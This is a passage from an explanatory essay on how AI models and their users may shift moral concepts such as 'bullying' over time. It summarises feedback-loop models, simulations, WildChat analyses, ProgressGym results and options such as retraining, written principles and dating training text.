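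(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below this threshold, everyone's estimate approaches the true value. Above it, the group grows more confident in a wrong value, because its members count the same evidence repeatedly. A user tells the AI something, the AI repeats it, and the user takes the reply as independent confirmation. The AI then learns from the user's increased confidence.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is 1, which is the threshold. Doubling both weights raises the product to 4. A million users would reach the threshold with weights of 0.001, but Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each person's view less weight as the group grows.

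The proof assumes that neither the people nor the AI correct for evidence that has already passed back and forth between them. Fact-checking, or knowledge the AI gains without relying on people, would weaken the effect, but the researchers leave open by how much. The quantity in the mathematical model also has a true value, whereas there may be no true answer to how broadly people should apply the word "bullying". If so, the mathematics can be a reason to expect usage to converge, but not to conclude that people have converged on a mistake.

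To see how this might look in language, the researchers had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions on four topics, including population decline, taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that read all 100 opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people repeatedly consulted the authority and revised their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on all four topics ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the average began near 0.5 and finished around 0.9.

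This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the set-up made agreement likely. The instructions told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence about the topics. One model also played every part, so its biases may have determined which extreme the group reached.

The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, using conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree of topics, and concentrated on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure takes pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

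Diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ branch size) ÷ log(tree size)

In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shares a branch of 1,000, the ratio is 1,000 and diversity is 1 − 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The site switched to a newer model version three times in the data, and each time the trend in diversity turned downwards. Other measures of diversity gave less consistent results. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant.

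Qiu and colleagues describe this as "partially supporting the hypothesis" and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might simply suit some tasks better and attract more requests for them. The measure also tracks the concepts people mention rather than their beliefs, so users could write about fewer moral topics while disagreeing about them more than before.

None of this shows a moral word passing from models into human speech. The experiments on influence concern opinions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

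Researchers could test whether models spread moral words to people by checking whether changes in machine-written text come before changes in human text. For a similar comparison between two kinds of human writing, Haslam and colleagues report that changes in psychology abstracts over 40 years rarely preceded matching changes in general American text, although psychologists are a plausible source of the broadened concepts. If a model's influence on moral vocabulary is equally subtle, it may be hard to detect.

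### Following current opinion

A developer could avoid keeping a model tied to one year's norms by retraining it often on recent text and ratings, or by letting each assistant adapt to its user. But an assistant that adapts this way still learns from its user's past.

Tomašev and colleagues studied this delay with a mathematical model of users and personal assistants. Conditions in the society change steadily, and so do the values that suit them. Users learn from experience at rate w, and each assistant updates its picture of its user at rate λ. The assistant also draws the user towards that picture with strength α. In the long run:

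Lag = speed of change × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

With the study's default settings (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05), users lag 40 time steps behind conditions, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24, so frequent updating removes most of the extra delay.

The delay grows if laws and customs follow what people think. In an extension of the model, institutions respond to average opinion and users respond to institutions. If institutions adjust at the same rate as users learn, the default assistant slows social change from a half to a third of the pace that outside conditions alone would produce. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

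The case for keeping up depends on the new norms being better, which the model assumes. Its authors acknowledge that it can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that a strong pull towards earlier values might protect people when the change is harmful. They also suggest weakening an assistant's pull whenever its user falls behind conditions. To do that with moral values, a developer would need to know which values suit current conditions, and people usually disagree about that.

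Recent opinion may also be a passing fashion. A model retrained every year might have followed the rise and later fall of words for prejudice in American news, regardless of whether the rise reflected moral learning or an editorial habit. Developers would also have to decide whose opinion to follow, since liberals and conservatives often disagree about what counts as prejudice.

### Keeping to written principles

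Written principles let people see and dispute a developer's choices. A company could write that repeated, unwanted conduct counts as bullying once the person has asked for it to stop. Its assistant would then have a reason to take Arlene's complaint seriously in any year. But the meanings of "unwanted" and "conduct" can widen too, and a developer can't define every word. Anthropic's constitution, for instance, uses many ethical terms in their ordinary sense.

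Detailed rules leave less room for drift but fit new cases badly. Tomašev and colleagues expect principles that favour judgement to cope better with change. However, relying more on judgement probably also lets in more of any drift the model learned from its training text.

Principles can also reduce the variety of norms in a society. In an appendix, Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed set of developer's values that influences every assistant. They imagine two communities whose circumstances suit opposite values, +1 and −1, and set the developer's values at 0. The table applies their formula to the default settings, assuming that the developer's values influence each assistant as strongly as its user does.

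| Influence on the communities | Where their values settle |
|---|---|
| Personalised assistants only | +1 and −1 |
| Developer's values | +0.50 and −0.50 |
| Contact between the communities | +0.33 and −0.33 |
| Contact and developer's values | +0.25 and −0.25 |

Personalisation delays change but doesn't make the communities more alike, because under stable conditions each assistant eventually matches its user. Applying one moderate set of principles to everyone halves the distance between the communities, even if they never meet. The size of this effect depends on invented settings, and nobody has measured how strongly a real constitution influences users' values.

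Assistants can also become more alike by learning from one another's output. In another simulation, two users had no contact with each other, but their assistants' representations of them converged, and each assistant ended up misrepresenting its own user.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that context-dependent principles might preserve more variety. A school and a newspaper could then use different definitions of bullying. The developer would still have to decide which communities get their own principles, and what to do when Arlene and her employer belong to different communities.

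### Extrapolating moral progress

If societies tend to correct their moral mistakes, a developer might try to align a model with the norms people will hold later. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest formal attempt at this. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, which spans nine centuries. They further trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 separately on each century's text, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. To compare values, they asked each model 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews and reduced its answers to 19 numbers.

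An AI system under test moves through the centuries one at a time and learns from each stand-in's preferences between answers. It faces three tasks:

- In Follow, it has to match the values of the current century.
- In Predict, it earns more for coming close to the values of later centuries.
- In Coevolve, the stand-in also learns from the AI's output, and the score depends on how close the stand-in comes to later values.

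The researchers tested lifelong methods, which train the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive, and extrapolative methods, which predict preferences from the trend across earlier centuries and train the AI on those predictions. The predictions use either a simple (first-order) or a more complex (second-order) projection. The researchers combined each kind of method with DPO and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model. For Follow and Predict, the table shows the better of two versions of each method, one that builds on the previous century's AI and one that starts afresh. Scores are comparable only within a task.

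| Task | Training | Lifelong | First-order extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | RLHF | 4.28 | 6.24 | 6.75 |
| Follow | DPO | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| Predict | RLHF | 23.25 | 27.16 | 29.49 |
| Predict | DPO | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Coevolve | RLHF | 38.65 | Failed | Failed |
| Coevolve | DPO | 36.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

Extrapolation helped on the first two tasks when combined with RLHF, but a lifelong method, which makes no predictions, scored best on Predict. On Coevolve, second-order extrapolation with DPO narrowly beat the lifelong method with RLHF, while extrapolation with RLHF left the AI unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

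The stand-ins, like other modern models further trained on old text, are doubtful substitutes for people of the past. The researchers report that the models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. More than 99% of the documents are in English, so the trends the models do reflect come largely from one part of the world.

Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. Yet two of their tasks give more credit for resembling the norms of later centuries, so if a society's norms had become crueller, an AI that anticipated this would have scored well. The researchers also mention using AI systems to assist with moral philosophy. That approach could assess a change by the arguments for it rather than by when it happened.

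The time steps are too long to capture concept creep. Psychologists widened "bullying" within a few decades, but one model covers the whole twentieth century. Even with shorter steps, the trend wouldn't show where the concept ought to stop. Suppose 20% of people would have called the pranks on Arlene bullying in 1985, 45% in 1995 and 70% in 2005. A straight line gives 95% for 2015 and an impossible 120% for 2025. A developer who followed the trend for long enough would have an assistant that treats trivial acts, such as borrowing a stapler once, as bullying.

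### Reweighting or dating the text

Developers could instead counteract drift in the training data by giving older text more weight. This should make a model less likely to call Arlene's treatment bullying, but the model would also pick up other attitudes from the period, such as those about whether married women should take paid work. A developer could try to select documents only for how they use particular words, but the writers who used those words in the older way often held the older attitudes too.

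Any correction also needs a baseline, a year whose usage the developer treats as neutral. Arlene's colleagues are not bullies by the usage of 1975 but probably are by that of 2015, and there is no special reason to treat either year's usage as correct. Choosing 1975 because it came before concept creep assumes that the widening was an error, which the evidence on its benefits and harms doesn't establish.

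Labelling each training document with its date would give users more choice over which period's meanings a model uses. A historian could ask for the sense of "trauma" in 1970, and a personnel manager for the present one. The labels would have to record when people wrote the text, which web crawls often don't reveal. A model might also make little use of them, since naming a year hardly changed the verb tenses in van Adrichem and colleagues' test, though training with labels might work better than an instruction added afterwards. Most people who ask whether someone is bullying them won't name a year, so the developer will still have to choose one for them.
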